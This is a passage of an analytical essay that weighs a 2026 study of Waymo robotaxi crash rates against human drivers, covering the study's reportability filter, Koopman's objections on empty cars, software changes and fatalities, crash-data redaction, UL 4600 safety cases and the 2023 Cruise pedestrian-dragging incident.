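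Robotaxi and human crash counts are hard to compare directly because robotaxi companies have had to report very minor contacts, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles without a human driver.

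The researchers compared them with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers in the same urban areas, over 222 billion miles. They left out freeways, where Waymo wasn't yet driving without a human.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
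| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Two crashes are too few to estimate the reduction in Austin. San Francisco had 25, which is still so few that the true reduction there could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The estimate for the total is much more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

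The weakest step is the judgment about which crashes people would report. The researchers rejected 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor, leaving 64. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so its advantage would disappear only if they were wrong about 139 of the 308, or 45%, which seems unlikely. They also looked for signs of police involvement in the crashes they had rejected and found them in 16%. Adding back 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would raise its total to about 113, still 44% below the human rate.

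A harder problem is that Waymo and human drivers may have driven on different kinds of streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes miles by speed limit for either group, so the researchers couldn't correct for this.

### How far Koopman's objections hold

By the fall of 2026, Koopman was arguing that studies of this type don't account for software changes or the role of remote operators, and that they count miles driven by empty cars, which have no occupants who could be injured. He also objected to comparing robotaxis with human drivers from the pandemic years, when American roads were unusually deadly.

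The pandemic has little effect on this comparison because Waymo drove about 40 million of its 50 million miles in 2024. In that year alone, its crash rate was 71% below the rate for human drivers.

Koopman is right that empty cars bias the comparison, but a rough correction leaves most of Waymo's advantage. Empty cars account for 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this helps explain why Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes. In their figures, 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 6 of 31 for empty ones. At the occupied cars' rate, there would have been about 29 such crashes in total instead of 21. If unknown outcomes also count as injuries for human drivers, Waymo's rate goes from 75% below theirs to 66% below.

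His point about software is that good results from 2024 don't show that a later version will be safe. Teoh and colleagues are somewhat reassured by earlier studies, which found reductions of 55% and 64% and suggest that Waymo has kept its cars safe through many changes. But they add that their result may not apply to new locations or other companies. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of quirks into problems. The crash record also reflects the help that remote operators give the cars, so it might get worse if a company spread the same number of operators over many more cars.

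Deaths remain the biggest gap in the evidence. The 64 crashes killed nobody, but human drivers in the comparison group had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have roughly a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's 220 million miles are better evidence, and they exceed the 100 million that Koopman once told Congress was the minimum for judging the effect on deaths. Yoshida and Koopman now write that the answer is still hundreds of millions of miles away. The mileage calculation partly supports this, since even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 255 million miles on unchanged software to show that it matched the human rate of 2016.

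The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that anyone can download the reports of Waymo's serious crashes, so critics overreach when they call the company's data secret. The journalist Timothy Lee, whose team checks those reports, said there was "nothing obvious" missing from what Waymo releases for its crash statistics. However, Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out part of nearly every crash description in the downloadable reports, and sometimes all of it. Only Waymo publishes its full driverless mileage, so nobody outside Zoox can calculate a comparable crash rate for Zoox.

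Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars crash less than human drivers do, and that a company can achieve this without announcing UL 4600 conformance. UL 4600's supporters have no comparable evidence that conformance prevents crashes. But building a crash record takes tens of millions of miles on roads shared with the public. A safety case is meant to help a company decide whether its vehicle is safe before it has such a record. Zoox had to make that decision about its robotaxi, and every company that launches after it will too.

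Crash rates also leave out a lot of bad driving. Yoshida and Koopman list robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and blocked emergency vehicles, often without hitting anything. Yoshida titled one of her 2026 articles "AV Is No Longer about Car Crashes. It's About Behaving," as she and Koopman mention in *Mid-Summer News*. Koopman (2023) had already urged San Francisco officials to collect reports of traffic violations and disrupted emergency responses along with crashes and injuries.

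He spoke to them on October 24, 2023, three weeks after the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in their city. A crash database records this as one collision, which a human driver started. Teoh and colleagues counted only two police-reportable pedestrian crashes for Cruise's driverless cars in the study period. The count doesn't show that the car pulled over after the collision, which made this crash notorious. A team working through the post-incident requirements that UL added in March 2023 would have had to ask how the car detects where an injured person is before it moves again. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October.
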